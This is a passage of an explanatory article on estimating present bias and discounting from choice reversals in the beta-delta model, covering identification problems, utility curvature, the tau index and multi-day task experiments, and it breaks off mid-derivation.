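# Estimating Present Bias and Discounting from Choice Reversals in the Beta-Delta Model

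## The beta-delta model and the two kinds of choice reversal

The beta-delta model is a formula from behavioural economics for the weight people give to rewards and costs at different dates. Economists use it to describe people who intend to wait for something better and then don't. For example, someone might prefer $100 today to $110 in a week, but prefer $110 in five weeks to $100 in four. In both cases they would get an extra $10 for waiting one more week, but they accept only when the wait starts in four weeks. The model accounts for this with two numbers. Beta captures the extra weight people give to anything immediate, and delta captures ordinary impatience. Experimenters use choices like these to estimate the two numbers, which is harder than it seems.

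### Exponential discounting and the beta-delta formula

The standard economic model of such choices, exponential discounting, has only one number. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, credit it to the economist Paul Samuelson, who set it out in 1937. A person standing in period t values the future as

Uₜ = uₜ + δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …

Here Uₜ is the value of the whole stream as the person sees it in period t. Each u is the utility of a single period, meaning its satisfaction or, if negative, its unpleasantness. This period's utility is uₜ, the next period's is uₜ₊₁, and so on. The discount factor δ (delta) is greater than zero and at most one, and it multiplies utility once for every period of delay.

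If a period is a week and u(100) is the utility of receiving $100, then choosing $100 today over $110 in a week means u(100) > δu(110). Choosing $110 in five weeks over $100 in four means δ⁴u(100) < δ⁵u(110). Dividing both sides by δ⁴ gives u(100) < δu(110), which contradicts the first choice, so no value of δ fits both. The four weeks common to both later payments cancel out, and an exponential discounter with stable tastes cares only about the gap between payments.

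The beta-delta formula, as Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, write it, puts one more number in front of the future:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Beta (β) multiplies the weight on every future period once, however long the delay. The weights on successive periods are therefore 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, and so on. When beta equals 1, the formula is exponential discounting. A beta below 1 is present bias, and a beta above 1 is future bias.

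Now the two answers can live together. Today's $100 escapes beta while next week's $110 does not, so the choice of $100 requires u(100) to be greater than βδu(110). In the later pair both payments carry beta, which cancels along with the four weeks, and the choice of $110 still requires u(100) to be less than δu(110). Put together:

βδ < u(100)/u(110) < δ

A person can prefer the smaller payment when it is immediate but the larger one when both are delayed only if beta is below 1. Collins, in *Present bias examples*, works through a nearly identical pair of choices with beta and delta both at 0.95 and each dollar counting as one unit of utility. Next week's $110 is then worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 110, or about $99.28, slightly less than $100 today. If the same $100 and $110 are instead paid in weeks four and five, they are worth about $77.38 and $80.86 today, so the person prefers the larger payment.

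The meaning of both delta and beta depends on the length of the period. A delta of 0.95 per year describes a rather patient person, but a delta of 0.95 per week compounds to about 0.07 per year, which would make next year nearly worthless. Beta does not compound, but the modeller's choice of period determines where the present ends and the future begins. The formula also discounts utility rather than cash. The worked example treats $110 as if the person enjoyed all of it on the day it arrived, but as Cohen and colleagues point out, people with savings or credit do not need to consume a payment on that day.

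### Static and dynamic reversals

So far the person has answered both questions on the same day. This kind of flip, in which both rewards are delayed equally and the decision date stays fixed, is called a static reversal. In a dynamic reversal, the payment dates stay fixed and the person breaks a plan because their preference changes as time passes. For example, today the person chooses $110 in week five over $100 in week four, but in week four they take the $100, which is now available immediately.

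Dynamic reversals occur as readily with effort as with money. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 and eight hours of it on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on February 1, but that most people would put the job off when April 1 came.

If beta, delta and tastes all stay fixed, a static reversal implies a dynamic one. In week four the person compares u(100) with βδu(110). This is the same comparison they made today about today's money, so they make the same choice. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) gives the general version. The weight on week five relative to week four is δ when seen from today but βδ once week four arrives, so the person then applies a discount they would not have chosen today.

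Nobody has asked the person anything in week four, so the inference assumes that the person will then treat "now against next week" just as they do today. This assumption is called time invariance. Halevy (2015) observes in *Time Consistency* that the two answers given today are not inconsistent in themselves, because they concern different payments.

People can show the static pattern and still keep to their plans. Someone with rent due tonight but none due in week four takes $100 today, prefers $110 in week five to $100 in week four, and still prefers to wait when week four comes. Someone else doubts that the experimenter will ever pay, and so prefers money today to any promised payment. In Halevy's example, if the payment really is there in week four, this subject may be willing to leave it for another week.

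The economist Robert Strotz drew the underlying distinction in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He asked why he might give special weight to drinking champagne next September 26. The reason could be how far off the day is, or that it is his birthday. Only a weight that depends on distance changes as the day approaches, which can give him cause to revise his plan. Ericson and Laibson note more generally that plans will hold however far the weights on future dates depart from the exponential pattern, provided the person agrees at every date on the weight each calendar date deserves.

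A dynamic reversal can also occur without a static one. Someone might choose the larger sum in both of today's questions, then run short of cash in week four and switch to the smaller one. Detecting this requires asking the same people at two different times, as Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) did in *Four days later in Cincinnati*. Their respondents chose between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one several weeks ahead, and chose again immediately before the smaller sum was due.

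### Whether people see it coming

A person who will reverse a choice in week four may or may not foresee it today. Economists use beta-hat (β̂) for the value of beta that people think their future selves will have. Sophisticated people have a beta-hat equal to their true beta. Naive people are present-biased but believe they won't be by the next decision, so their beta-hat is 1. Partially naive people know they will be biased but underestimate how much, so their beta-hat is between beta and 1.

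If the person in the example has a delta of 0.95 and a beta of 0.7, and a dollar is again one unit of utility, then in week four the $110 due a week later will feel like about $73, and the person will take the $100. A naive person expects it to feel like $104.50 and so expects to wait. A sophisticated person expects to take the $100. A partially naive person may predict either choice, depending on beta-hat. With a beta-hat of 0.98, the person expects the $110 to feel like about $102 and wrongly predicts waiting. With a beta-hat of 0.8, the person expects it to feel like about $84 and correctly predicts taking the $100, but still underestimates the bias, so a correct forecast of one choice doesn't prove that a person knows their own beta.

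All these people have the same beta and delta, so in the two-payment task they all prefer the $110 when asked in advance and take the $100 when it is available immediately. We therefore can't infer beta-hat from the reversal alone. Foresight shows up in other behaviour, above all in commitment, where a person pays to remove a future option or attaches a penalty to it. Naive people see no need for commitment because they don't expect to reverse their choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the existence of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that some people are sophisticated. They also note that people keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today, and conclude that most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive.

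Beta-hat affects behaviour, and awareness of one's own present bias can help or hurt. O'Donoghue and Rabin analyse a person who must do something exactly once before a deadline. If the cost comes first and the benefit later, as with writing a paper, naive people can put it off repeatedly because each time they are sure they will do it tomorrow. Sophisticated people expect to be tempted to delay again tomorrow, so they start sooner. If the reward comes first, as with seeing a film, sophisticated people may do worse. They foresee that they will give in near the end, so they have less reason to hold out just before then, and therefore less reason to hold out in earlier periods. They may take a poor reward early, while naive people hold out for longer because they overestimate their future self-control.

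### Which values could have produced these choices?

The beta-delta model predicts choices from given values of beta and delta. To estimate these parameters, the experimenter starts with observed choices and works out which values could have produced them. Economists call a parameter point identified if the data and assumptions together leave exactly one possible value, and set identified if they only narrow it to a range.

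The choices in the opening example only set-identify beta and delta. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the choices are consistent with any delta above ten elevenths, as long as beta times delta is below ten elevenths. Collins's pair of 0.95 and 0.95 qualifies, as does a beta of 0.6 with a delta of 0.99, the pair Laibson used to draw an illustrative curve. People with these two pairs would make the same choices, but next week's $110 is worth about 72 cents less than $100 now to the first person and almost $35 less to the second.

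To get a point estimate rather than a range, the experimenter needs to know more than which option the person chose. It would help to find the exact sum next week that the person values as much as $100 today, and the exact sum in week five that they value as much as $100 in week four. Even then, the estimate depends on an assumption about how dollars translate into utility. It also assumes that the beta-delta formula is correct, so a beta of 0.8 is the best-fitting value within the model and does not by itself establish that the person has present bias.

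### Where the model came from

Strotz asked whether people who are free to reconsider a plan would stick to it if nothing unexpected happened. He proved that when the weight on a future date depends on how far away it is, only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that they will. In his example, a man in 1956 plans how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958. Under constant discounting, the two years have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, so he keeps his plan. Under any other pattern, he has reason to revise it. Strotz called people who don't notice this conflict between their plans and their later preferences spendthrifts. Those who do notice it can bind themselves in advance or settle for the best plan among those they will actually follow.

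The formula came from Phelps and Pollak's (1968) *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, which studied how much each generation saves for later ones. There, uₜ stood for the utility of a whole generation. In a passage quoted in *Perfect and total altruism* (2008), Phelps and Pollak used "perfect altruism" for the case where a generation gives itself no special weight, which is equivalent to a beta of 1.

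Laibson applied the formula to a single life, replacing the generations with a person's successive selves. He wanted a tractable approximation of hyperbolic discounting, so he called the formula "quasi-hyperbolic". Hyperbolic discounting is a smooth curve that falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, and psychologists had fitted it to the choices of animals and later of people. The consumers in Laibson's model foresee their own reversals and put money into assets that they can't quickly sell. O'Donoghue and Rabin then introduced the term "present-biased preferences" and compared sophisticated and naive people, where earlier work had mostly assumed one or the other.

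By then psychologists had evidence of reversals. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays while keeping the time between the two rewards fixed. As both delays shrank, 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger reward to the smaller. Kirby and Herrnstein concluded that economists should give up the axiom that only the time between the rewards matters. Results like this helped make reversals the characteristic sign of present bias.

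Kirby and Herrnstein's result is strong evidence against exponential discounting in its simplest form, but weaker evidence for beta-delta. The reversals are static, because the experimenters changed the delays in the questions. Kirby and Herrnstein also had hyperbolic discounting in mind, which allows a switch however far away the earlier reward is, whereas the beta-delta formula with stable tastes allows one only as that reward becomes immediate.

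Even exponential discounting can produce reversals if people discount small sums faster than large ones, as many studies have found. Suppose a person multiplies the $110 by 0.90 for each week of delay and the $100 by 0.88. Next week's $110 is then worth $99, so the person prefers $100 today. The $100 in week four and the $110 in week five are worth about $60 and $65, so the person plans to wait for the larger payment. The person would abandon that plan when week four came, even though the example doesn't include beta. The gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is admittedly large for two sums only $10 apart.

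Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022), in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, tested this possibility with hypothetical payments of £820 and £1,000. They used each participant's answers to estimate a separate discount rate for each sum, then used those rates to write new questions on which that participant should reverse. Among 107 participants, neither the hyperbolic nor the exponential version predicted well where the reversals would occur. The hyperbolic version predicted somewhat better, although the exponential version generally fit the earlier answers more closely.

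## How reversals yield values of beta and delta, and how assumptions change them

How much a reversal narrows the range of possible values for beta and delta depends on the experimenter's other questions and assumptions. Modest changes in those assumptions can substantially change the estimate of beta.

### What one reversal rules out

Take again the person who prefers $100 today to $110 next week, but $110 in week five to $100 in week four. With linear utility, meaning that every extra dollar adds the same amount of utility, these choices require beta times delta to be below 100/110, or about 0.909, and delta itself to be above 0.909. So

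β < 0.909/δ, where δ is above 0.909 and at most 1.

The ceiling on beta therefore depends on delta. It is 0.909 if delta is 1 and 0.957 if delta is 0.95, and it approaches 1 as delta falls towards 0.909.

The choices set no lower bound on beta above zero. Someone with a beta of 0.01 would be extraordinarily impatient, giving up next week's $110 for about a dollar today, but they would answer both questions exactly as this person did. They would take today's $100, and beta would not affect their choice between weeks four and five. To get a lower bound, the experimenter has to see the person turn down an immediate reward for a later one. If the person turns down $100 today for $150 next week, beta times delta must be above 0.667, and since delta is at most 1, beta must be above 0.667 as well. Choices about chores on three dates give bounds by similar reasoning.

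Experimenters usually collect such answers with a multiple price list, a series of choices in which one option gets steadily better or worse until the person switches. Suppose the person prefers $100 today to $120 next week but would wait for $130. Then beta times delta lies between 0.769 and 0.833. If the same person prefers $100 in week four to $104 in week five but would wait for $106, delta lies between 0.943 and 0.962. Beta therefore lies between 0.80 (0.769/0.962) and 0.88 (0.833/0.943).

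### From a range to a single value

With fine enough steps, the experimenter can find the amounts at which the person is indifferent. Suppose $100 now is exactly as good as $125 in a week, and $100 in four weeks is exactly as good as $105 in five. Still assuming linear utility,

βδ = 100/125 = 0.80

δ = 100/105 = 0.952

β = 0.80/0.952 = 0.84.

The person discounts by about 5% for any week of waiting and by a further 16% for anything that isn't immediate.

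An experimenter who had asked only about today and next week would know that βδ is 0.80 but would have to assume a value for delta. Many researchers set delta at 1. Here that assumption gives a beta of 0.80 instead of 0.84, because it attributes all of the person's impatience to beta. It also contradicts the person's other answer, since someone with a delta of 1 would take $104 in week five over $100 in week four, and this person wouldn't.

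Assuming that delta is 1 can be harmless over a single week. If people discount by 10% a year, their weekly delta is 0.998, and setting it to 1 makes the estimate of beta about 0.2% too low. The error is larger when the delay is longer.

### Why longer delays make beta less certain

Let r be the value today of a dollar that arrives k periods from now. In the example, r is 0.80 and k is 1. In general r = βδᵏ, so

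β = r/δᵏ.

For a given answer r, this equation describes a curve of beta-delta pairs that fit the answer equally well. If someone is indifferent between $80 today and $100 in 30 days, beta depends on the daily delta as follows.

| Daily delta | The same delta over a year | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 0.995 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| 0.9926 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

A single answer is thus compatible with both strong present bias and no present bias, and it implies future bias if delta is below 0.9926. The daily deltas in the table differ by less than 1%, but the differences are not negligible when compounded over a month.

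Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln β = ln r − k ln δ, with slope −k. A 1% error in delta therefore shifts beta by about k% in the opposite direction. This approximation is rough when k is large. At 30 days, a delta 1% too high makes beta 26% too low, and a delta 1% too low makes it 35% too high.

Asking about several delays lets the experimenter estimate both parameters, but it doesn't remove this trade-off. If the model is right, plotting ln r against the delay gives a straight line with slope ln δ and height ln β at zero delay. When the smaller payment is always immediate, beta can be estimated only by extending that line back to zero delay. If random errors in the answers make the fitted line slightly too flat, the estimate of delta is too high and the estimate of beta is too low. The same difficulty arises outside the laboratory, where, according to *Identifying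 Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), researchers can estimate the product of beta and delta much more precisely than either alone.

Fixing delta at 1 makes the estimate of beta look more precise only because the researcher has picked one point on the curve in advance. The choice of delta also affects what the model predicts. Earlier work had solved a model of people who make gradual progress on a task and may abandon it, but only for a delta of 1. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2025) solved it for any delta above 0 and up to 1, and found that both the behaviour and the best way to intervene depend critically on delta.

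### Period length and time horizon

Converting delta from one unit of time to another does not change the model's predictions if the boundary of the present stays where it was. A weekly delta of 0.952 is a daily delta of about 0.993, and beta is 0.84 either way. But if the modeller works in months and counts the whole first month as the present, $100 today and $125 next week fall in the same period. Neither amount is discounted by beta or delta, so the model predicts that everyone will wait for the $125 and cannot explain why the person in the example is indifferent.

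In theoretical work too, the predictions of models of saving with present bias are often sensitive to the modeller's choice of time-step, as Laibson and Maxted note in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*. They identify a range of time-steps that gives practically identical predictions and includes the psychologically plausible lengths of "the present".

Acland (2025) shows with online survey data that estimates of beta and delta also depend on the longest delay in the data and on whether the delays are in months or years. Acland advises using the estimates "only with great caution, if at all" when their size matters.

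One reason this could happen is that people don't discount the way the formula assumes. For example, someone might discount hyperbolically, giving a payment t months away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t). Payments one and two months away then get weights of 0.909 and 0.833. Fitting beta and delta to those two weights gives a monthly delta of 0.917 and a beta of 0.99, so the person seems to have almost no present bias. Payments 12 and 24 months away get weights of 0.455 and 0.294, which give a monthly delta of 0.964 and a beta of 0.70. Beta differs even though the person's preferences are the same, because the hyperbolic curve keeps flattening after the first period, while the beta-delta formula puts all the flattening at the start.

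### What the utility of money does to beta

So far $125 has been 25% better than $100. If extra dollars matter less the more one has, it isn't. Suppose the utility of a payment is the square root of its dollar amount. Then $100 is worth 10 units and $125 about 11.18, so the person who needs $125 to wait a week is asking for only 12% more utility. The same two indifference points now give

βδ = √(100/125) = 0.894

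δ = √(100/105) = 0.976

β = 0.894/0.976 = 0.92.

The apparent present bias has halved, even though the person gave the same answers. When the choice concerns work, assumptions about how much people dislike effort, or about what they learn between decisions, can have a similar effect.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, describe the assumption of linear utility as a commonly recognised source of bias in the standard methods. Experimenters often find discount rates far above market interest rates, and researchers have often attributed these high rates to present bias. If utility is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, some of the apparent impatience comes from assuming that utility is linear.

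Asking more questions of the same type won't solve the problem. Benoît and Ok (2005), in *Delay Aversion*, point out that when people choose between single payments on different dates, even an exponential discounter's delta is arbitrary. Whatever delta the researcher picks between 0 and 1, some utility function makes it fit the choices. The argument carries over to beta-delta. When a person is indifferent between a smaller immediate payment x and a larger payment y in k periods,

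u(x) = βδᵏu(y).

Raise both sides to any positive power a:

u(x)ᵃ = βᵃ(δᵃ)ᵏu(y)ᵃ.

This is again a beta-delta formula, with βᵃ in place of beta, δᵃ in place of delta and a different utility function. The same substitution works when both payments are in the future. The two versions therefore predict the same choice between any two single dated payments, so no number of such choices can distinguish them. Square-root utility is the case where a is one half, which changes beta from 0.84 to its square root, 0.92. With fourth-root utility, beta would be 0.96. If beta is below 1 in one version, it is below 1 in all of them, so if the model is right, the choices can still show that a person has present bias. They cannot show how strong it is without outside information about utility.

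Some researchers get that information from choices between gambles, assuming that people dislike risk because each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014), in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time are different preferences, so measuring one may not accurately measure the other. They propose a method that doesn't require measuring utility.

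### Annuity compensations

The experimenter keeps the rewards fixed and varies the dates. In the beta-delta model, the next period has a weight of βδ relative to the present, while each later period has a weight of δ relative to the one before. With present bias, β is less than 1, so the weight falls more between now and the next period than over any later step of the same length. The experimenter can lengthen a later step until the person discounts it as much as the first, then use that length to estimate β.

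If beta equals delta, the weight on period 1 relative to now is βδ = δ². The weight on period 3 relative to period 1 is also δ². So the person will make the same trades between periods 1 and 3 as between now and period 1.

Usually no single later period gives an exact match, but a set of payments can. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki call such a set an annuity. If M is the set of periods in which it pays, it matches the first step when

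β = the sum of δᵗ⁻² over all periods t in M.

Montiel Olea and Strzalecki prove that, for any beta up to 1, some annuity will match it as long as delta is at least 0.5. They build this annuity by going through the powers of delta in order and keeping each one that doesn't push the total above beta. For example, take a delta of 0.9 and a beta of 0.7. The first three powers, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, are too large. The fourth is 0.656, which leaves a gap of 0.044, and the next power small enough to fit is the thirtieth, at 0.042. So the annuity pays in periods 6 and 32, and then in later periods to close the remaining gap. If delta were below 0.5, skipping a power could leave a gap too large for all the later powers combined to fill.

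The theory also requires that one annuity work for every pair of rewards. Without that condition, a static reversal could arise because people judge immediate rewards with one utility function and future rewards with another, rather than because of beta. For example, they might care much more about a second helping when it is in front of them than when it is a month away, but value the first helping similarly at both times. That could produce a reversal, but beta could not describe it, because beta is a single number that multiplies all future utility.

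Montiel Olea and Strzalecki's experiment uses the simplest annuity, two payments in consecutive periods, because it would be impractical to offer subjects an ice cream now against one in period 6 and another in period 32. The experiment therefore gives a range of values for beta and delta instead of exact ones. In each choice, the subject will get one ice cream cone now and one in each of two later periods, and can add either an extra cone now or an extra cone in both later periods. Along a price list, the later pair moves further away until the subject switches to the extra cone now. Another list has the same questions with all the cones delayed by one period, so that none is immediate.

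The list with no immediate cone gives delta. Suppose a subject waits when the later pair comes in periods 25 and 26, but not when it comes in periods 37 and 38. Write g for the utility of an extra cone, that is, u(2) − u(1). Waiting for periods 25 and 26 means that

β(δ²⁵ + δ²⁶)g ≥ βδg.

Beta and g cancel, leaving δ²⁴ + δ²⁵ ≥ 1. Refusing to wait for periods 37 and 38 similarly gives δ³⁶ + δ³⁷ ≤ 1. Delta is therefore between about 0.972 and 0.981.

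Now suppose that in the list with an immediate cone, the same subject waits for a pair in periods 6 and 7 but not in periods 12 and 13. The immediate cone has a weight of 1, so beta no longer cancels, but g still does:

1/(δ⁶ + δ⁷) ≤ β ≤ 1/(δ¹² + δ¹³).

Substituting the range for delta gives a beta between 0.565 and 0.712. The experimenter needs to know only that two cones are better than one. The rewards could also be money or time off work.

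This freedom makes the ranges wide. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki tried the method in an online pilot with hypothetical money and hypothetical ice cream. About 500 subjects in each version passed the initial checks. In the money version, the analysis left out the third of them who switched back and forth within a list, which no one with stable, time-separable preferences should do. Many others never switched, so their answers fit both present and future bias. Among those who remained, at least 10% had a beta below 1 for money and at least 30% had a beta above 1. For ice cream, at least 10% were on each side. These results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how common present bias is, because the rewards weren't real and so many answers were unusable.

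The method can also imply a very large beta when people are more patient about the present than about the future, as Ito (2016) points out in *A note on three factor model of discounting*. If the list without an immediate cone gives a subject a delta of 0.9, but the subject will give up an immediate cone for one cone in period 24 and another in period 25, beta must be at least 6.6. Changing from amounts to dates does not make beta less sensitive to delta over long delays. Ito changes the formula to get more reasonable values.

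The method still assumes that the pleasure of a cone in one period doesn't depend on how many the person had in the period before. When the rewards are money, it also assumes that the person treats each payment as something to consume on the day it arrives.

### Present bias as extra delay

Bleichrodt, Potter van Loon and Prelec (2022), in *Beta-Delta or Delta-Tau?*, take a different way around the problem. Changing the utility function raises beta and delta to the same power, which multiplies both of their logarithms by the same number. The ratio of the logarithms therefore stays the same. They call it tau:

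τ = ln β/ln δ.

In the running example, linear utility gives ln 0.84/ln 0.952, which is 3.57 weeks. Square-root utility halves both logarithms and gives 3.57 weeks again.

Since δ raised to the power τ equals β, the weight on a payment t periods away becomes

βδᵗ = δ^(t + τ).

Tau is an extra delay that the person adds to everything that isn't immediate. The person in the example values $125 next week as much as an exponential discounter with the same delta would value $125 in 4.57 weeks.

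An experimenter can find tau by varying only the dates of the rewards. Suppose a person who is offered $100 now will wait at most one week for $125. If the $100 is some weeks away, they will wait up to 4.57 weeks past that date for the $125. Tau is the difference between the two waits, 3.57 weeks, and calculating it doesn't require a utility function. If the experimenter asks both questions today, using tau to predict whether the person will break plans still requires time invariance, the assumption that they will weigh immediate rewards against delayed ones in the future as they do today.

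Tau also measures how long a person is at risk of breaking a plan. Bleichrodt and colleagues give the example of someone with a beta of 0.5 and a monthly delta of 0.84, who expects a reward worth 60 units of utility in month 12. At some point before then, a reward worth 25 units will become available, and taking it means giving up the 60. If it comes before month 7, the person wants it, both today and when it arrives. If it comes after month 11, they want to turn it down today and will still do so when it arrives. Tau is the four months in between, when they will take the 25 even though today they would rather wait for the 60. Changing the size of the rewards moves this period earlier or later but doesn't change its length, unless today or month 12 cuts it short.

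Bleichrodt and colleagues object to the common use of beta as a measure of self-control problems because people with the same beta can differ in whether they break their own plans. Suppose two people both have a beta of one half, but one has a daily delta of one third and the other has a daily delta of two thirds. Tomorrow, each can take 25 units of utility at once or wait one more day for 60, and both will take the 25. The less patient person already prefers the 25 today, but the more patient one prefers the 60 today and so will break their own plan. Tau is 0.63 days for the less patient person and 1.71 days for the more patient one.

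Whether tau or beta is more useful depends on the purpose. *Beta-Delta or Tau-Delta?* (2017), an earlier draft, points out that beta is useful for finding how large a commitment a person needs to overcome procrastination, and tau for finding how long the commitment must last. An employer deciding how big a bonus would get people to start a job today would still need something like beta.

Tau is also very sensitive to delta when delta is close to 1. With a beta of 0.84, a weekly delta of 0.99 gives a tau of 17 weeks, and a weekly delta of 0.999 gives 174 weeks. If delta is exactly 1 and beta is below 1, tau is infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues accept this result. A person with these parameters gives all future dates equal weight and extra weight only to today, so they could break a plan however far off the later reward was. But researchers who set delta at 1 for convenience can't calculate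 tau.

The instability also affects comparisons between studies. Bleichrodt and colleagues list a beta of 0.34 and a monthly delta of 0.87 from Fang and Silverman (2009), which give a tau of 7.7 months. They also list a beta of 0.89 and a monthly delta of 0.99 from Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), which give a tau of 11.6 months. By this measure, the people in the second study are at risk for longer, even though their present bias is much milder. If their monthly delta were 0.98 instead of 0.99, their tau would be under six months and the order would flip.

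### The same Vietnamese answers under different assumptions

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested their index on data from experiments that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010, *Risk and Time Preferences*) ran with 181 people in nine Vietnamese villages. Each person made 75 choices between a sum of money that day and a larger sum three days to three months later. One choice, drawn at random, was for real money. To convince people that a later payment would come, the experimenters left the money with a trusted local person, usually the village head or the president of a women's association.

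Because the smaller sum was always available that day, no question compared two future payments. Beta had to be estimated from how people's answers changed with the length of the delay, so it depended heavily on the assumed shape of discounting. Tanaka and colleagues fitted several shapes. With beta fixed at 1, they got a daily discount rate of 2.1%. The beta-delta formula gave a beta of 0.644 and a daily rate of 0.8%. A more general formula, with an extra parameter that lets the discount rate change with delay, gave a beta of 0.820. The three versions explained 51.5%, 52.2% and 52.3% of the variation in choices. Statistical tests favoured the general formula, but the overall fit gives little reason to prefer a beta of 0.82 to 0.64.

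All of these estimates assume that utility is linear in money. But in the same sessions, Tanaka and colleagues measured how people valued money in lotteries, and the average answers implied that utility rises with roughly the 0.6th power of the amount. If the same curvature applied to the choices over time, a beta of 0.644 would become about 0.77. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki's objection to using risk attitudes this way applies here, so 0.77 is more an indication of how much the assumption matters than a corrected estimate.

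Bleichrodt and colleagues re-analysed the data with beta and delta and found an average beta of 0.65. None of the nine personal characteristics they examined, such as age, education and income, predicted beta. When they replaced beta with tau, the average tau was 85 days, and two of the characteristics did predict it. Tau was higher for people in the richer south of the country and for people who had won more in the lotteries. Bleichrodt and colleagues take both as signs of wealth and suggest that wealthier people are more patient but also have more use for ways to bind themselves. The evidence for this is not strong, because both results have p-values of 0.04, and with nine characteristics tested, one such result could easily turn up by chance.

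The tau estimate of 85 days is somewhat puzzling, because the average beta of 0.65 and the daily delta of 0.992 estimated with that beta imply a tau of about 54 days. For a single person, the two versions of the model are equivalent, so they must agree. But this analysis let either beta or tau vary linearly with each characteristic, and if beta varies linearly, tau generally does not. The 85 days and the delta of 0.9929 estimated with it imply a beta of about 0.55, so the seemingly neutral choice of which parameter to estimate changed the implied beta by about 0.1.

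### Differences between people

Bleichrodt and colleagues also estimated beta and delta for each villager and found a strong negative correlation of −0.53, so more patient people seemed to have more present bias. The correlation between delta and tau was −0.13 and not significant. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that beta and delta both partly measure impatience, while tau measures something distinct.

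This correlation is different from the curve β = r/δᵏ, which describes the many pairs of beta and delta that could explain one person's answer. The curve doesn't show whether patient people have lower betas than impatient ones. If everyone in a village had the same beta but a different delta, each person's answer would still produce a curve.

However, the curve can make estimates of beta and delta negatively correlated across villagers even if the true values are unrelated, because random mistakes that push a villager's estimate of delta up tend to push the estimate of beta down. Some of the −0.53 correlation may arise this way, but the analysis can't measure how much.

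Bleichrodt and colleagues also cite Dean and Ortoleva (2019) as evidence that a low beta with a high delta is unlikely. Dean and Ortoleva found that people who discount heavily between the present and the future also discount heavily between two future dates. But in the model the discount factor is βδ in the first case and δ in the second, so the two would be correlated even if everyone had the same beta.

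Averaging people's answers before estimating beta and delta can also make people look present-biased when they aren't. Suppose two people have no present bias. One doesn't discount, and the other has a monthly delta of 0.5. They give a payment one month away weights of 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75, and a payment two months away weights of 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. Fitting the beta-delta formula to these averages gives a delta of 0.625/0.75, or 0.83, and a beta of 0.75/0.83, or 0.90, which implies present bias. The average falls more slowly at longer delays because the impatient person's weight is already close to zero.

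*Decreasing Impatience* (2021) proves the much more general result that any pattern in which impatience declines with delay can arise from combining exponential discounters, all with a beta of 1. Its method of combining people is modelled on racetrack betting. The paper also notes that the arithmetic mean fails a basic requirement of time consistency.

In the two-person example, the geometric mean avoids this problem. Multiplying the two weights and taking the square root gives 0.707 for one month and 0.5 for two, so delta is 0.707 and beta is 1. This works because the model is a straight line in logarithms, and the average of straight lines is a straight line. The geometric mean still yields only one beta for the group, which could hide a mixture of present-biased and future-biased people. Estimating each person separately would reveal the mixture, but each estimate would rest on far fewer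 answers, so random mistakes would affect it more.

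## Three-stage tasks that show whether people foresee their own reversals

The methods described so far estimate beta and delta but give no information about beta-hat, the beta that people expect their future selves to have. Adding a third date can reveal beta-hat, because when a person can do a task on any of three days but can't commit to one in advance, their choice on the first day depends partly on what they think they will do on the second.

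### A task with three possible days

Suppose a person must do some chores on either day 1 or day 2. If they wait, they have to do the chores on day 2, so they have no later decision to predict. Two people with the same beta and delta therefore make the same choice, even if one is naive and the other sophisticated. If day 3 is also available, a person who waits on day 1 will choose again on day 2, so on day 1 they have to predict what they will choose.

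*Task completion without commitment* (Freeman and Laughren, 2024) reports an experiment that used schedules of this kind. In one, the task can be finished with 16 chores on day 1, 20 on day 2 or 25 on day 3. If a person has a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1, and finds every chore equally unpleasant, they give chores on any later day 30% less weight than chores today.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
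| Chores required | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| How heavy they feel on day 1 | 16 | 14 | 17.5 |
| How heavy they feel on day 2 | | 20 | 17.5 |

If only days 1 and 2 are available, the person waits for day 2, because 14 is less than 16. If only days 2 and 3 are available, they wait for day 3, because on day 2 the 25 chores feel like 17.5. But if only days 1 and 3 are available, they work on day 1, because 16 is less than 17.5. Their choices form a cycle: day 2 over day 1, day 3 over day 2, and day 1 over day 3.

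Now suppose all three days are available. On day 1, the person would most like to do the task on day 2. A naive person waits because they think they will have no present bias on day 2 and will prefer 20 chores then to 25 on day 3. But when day 2 comes, doing 20 chores that day feels worse than doing 25 the next day, so they wait again and finish on day 3. A sophisticated person knows on day 1 that they would put the task off on day 2. Waiting would leave them with 25 chores on day 3, so they do the 16 chores on day 1.

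Awareness saves the sophisticated person nine chores, although they still don't get the day they wanted most.

### What the choices imply about beta and beta-hat

An experimenter who sees the cycle but doesn't know the person's beta can work backwards. If the unpleasantness of the task is proportional to the number of chores, the three pairwise choices mean that

day 2 over day 1: 20βδ < 16

day 3 over day 2: 25βδ < 20

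day 1 over day 3: 16 < 25βδ²

The first two inequalities both require βδ to be below 0.80, because the number of chores rises by the same proportion each day. The last requires βδ² to be above 0.64. Together they give

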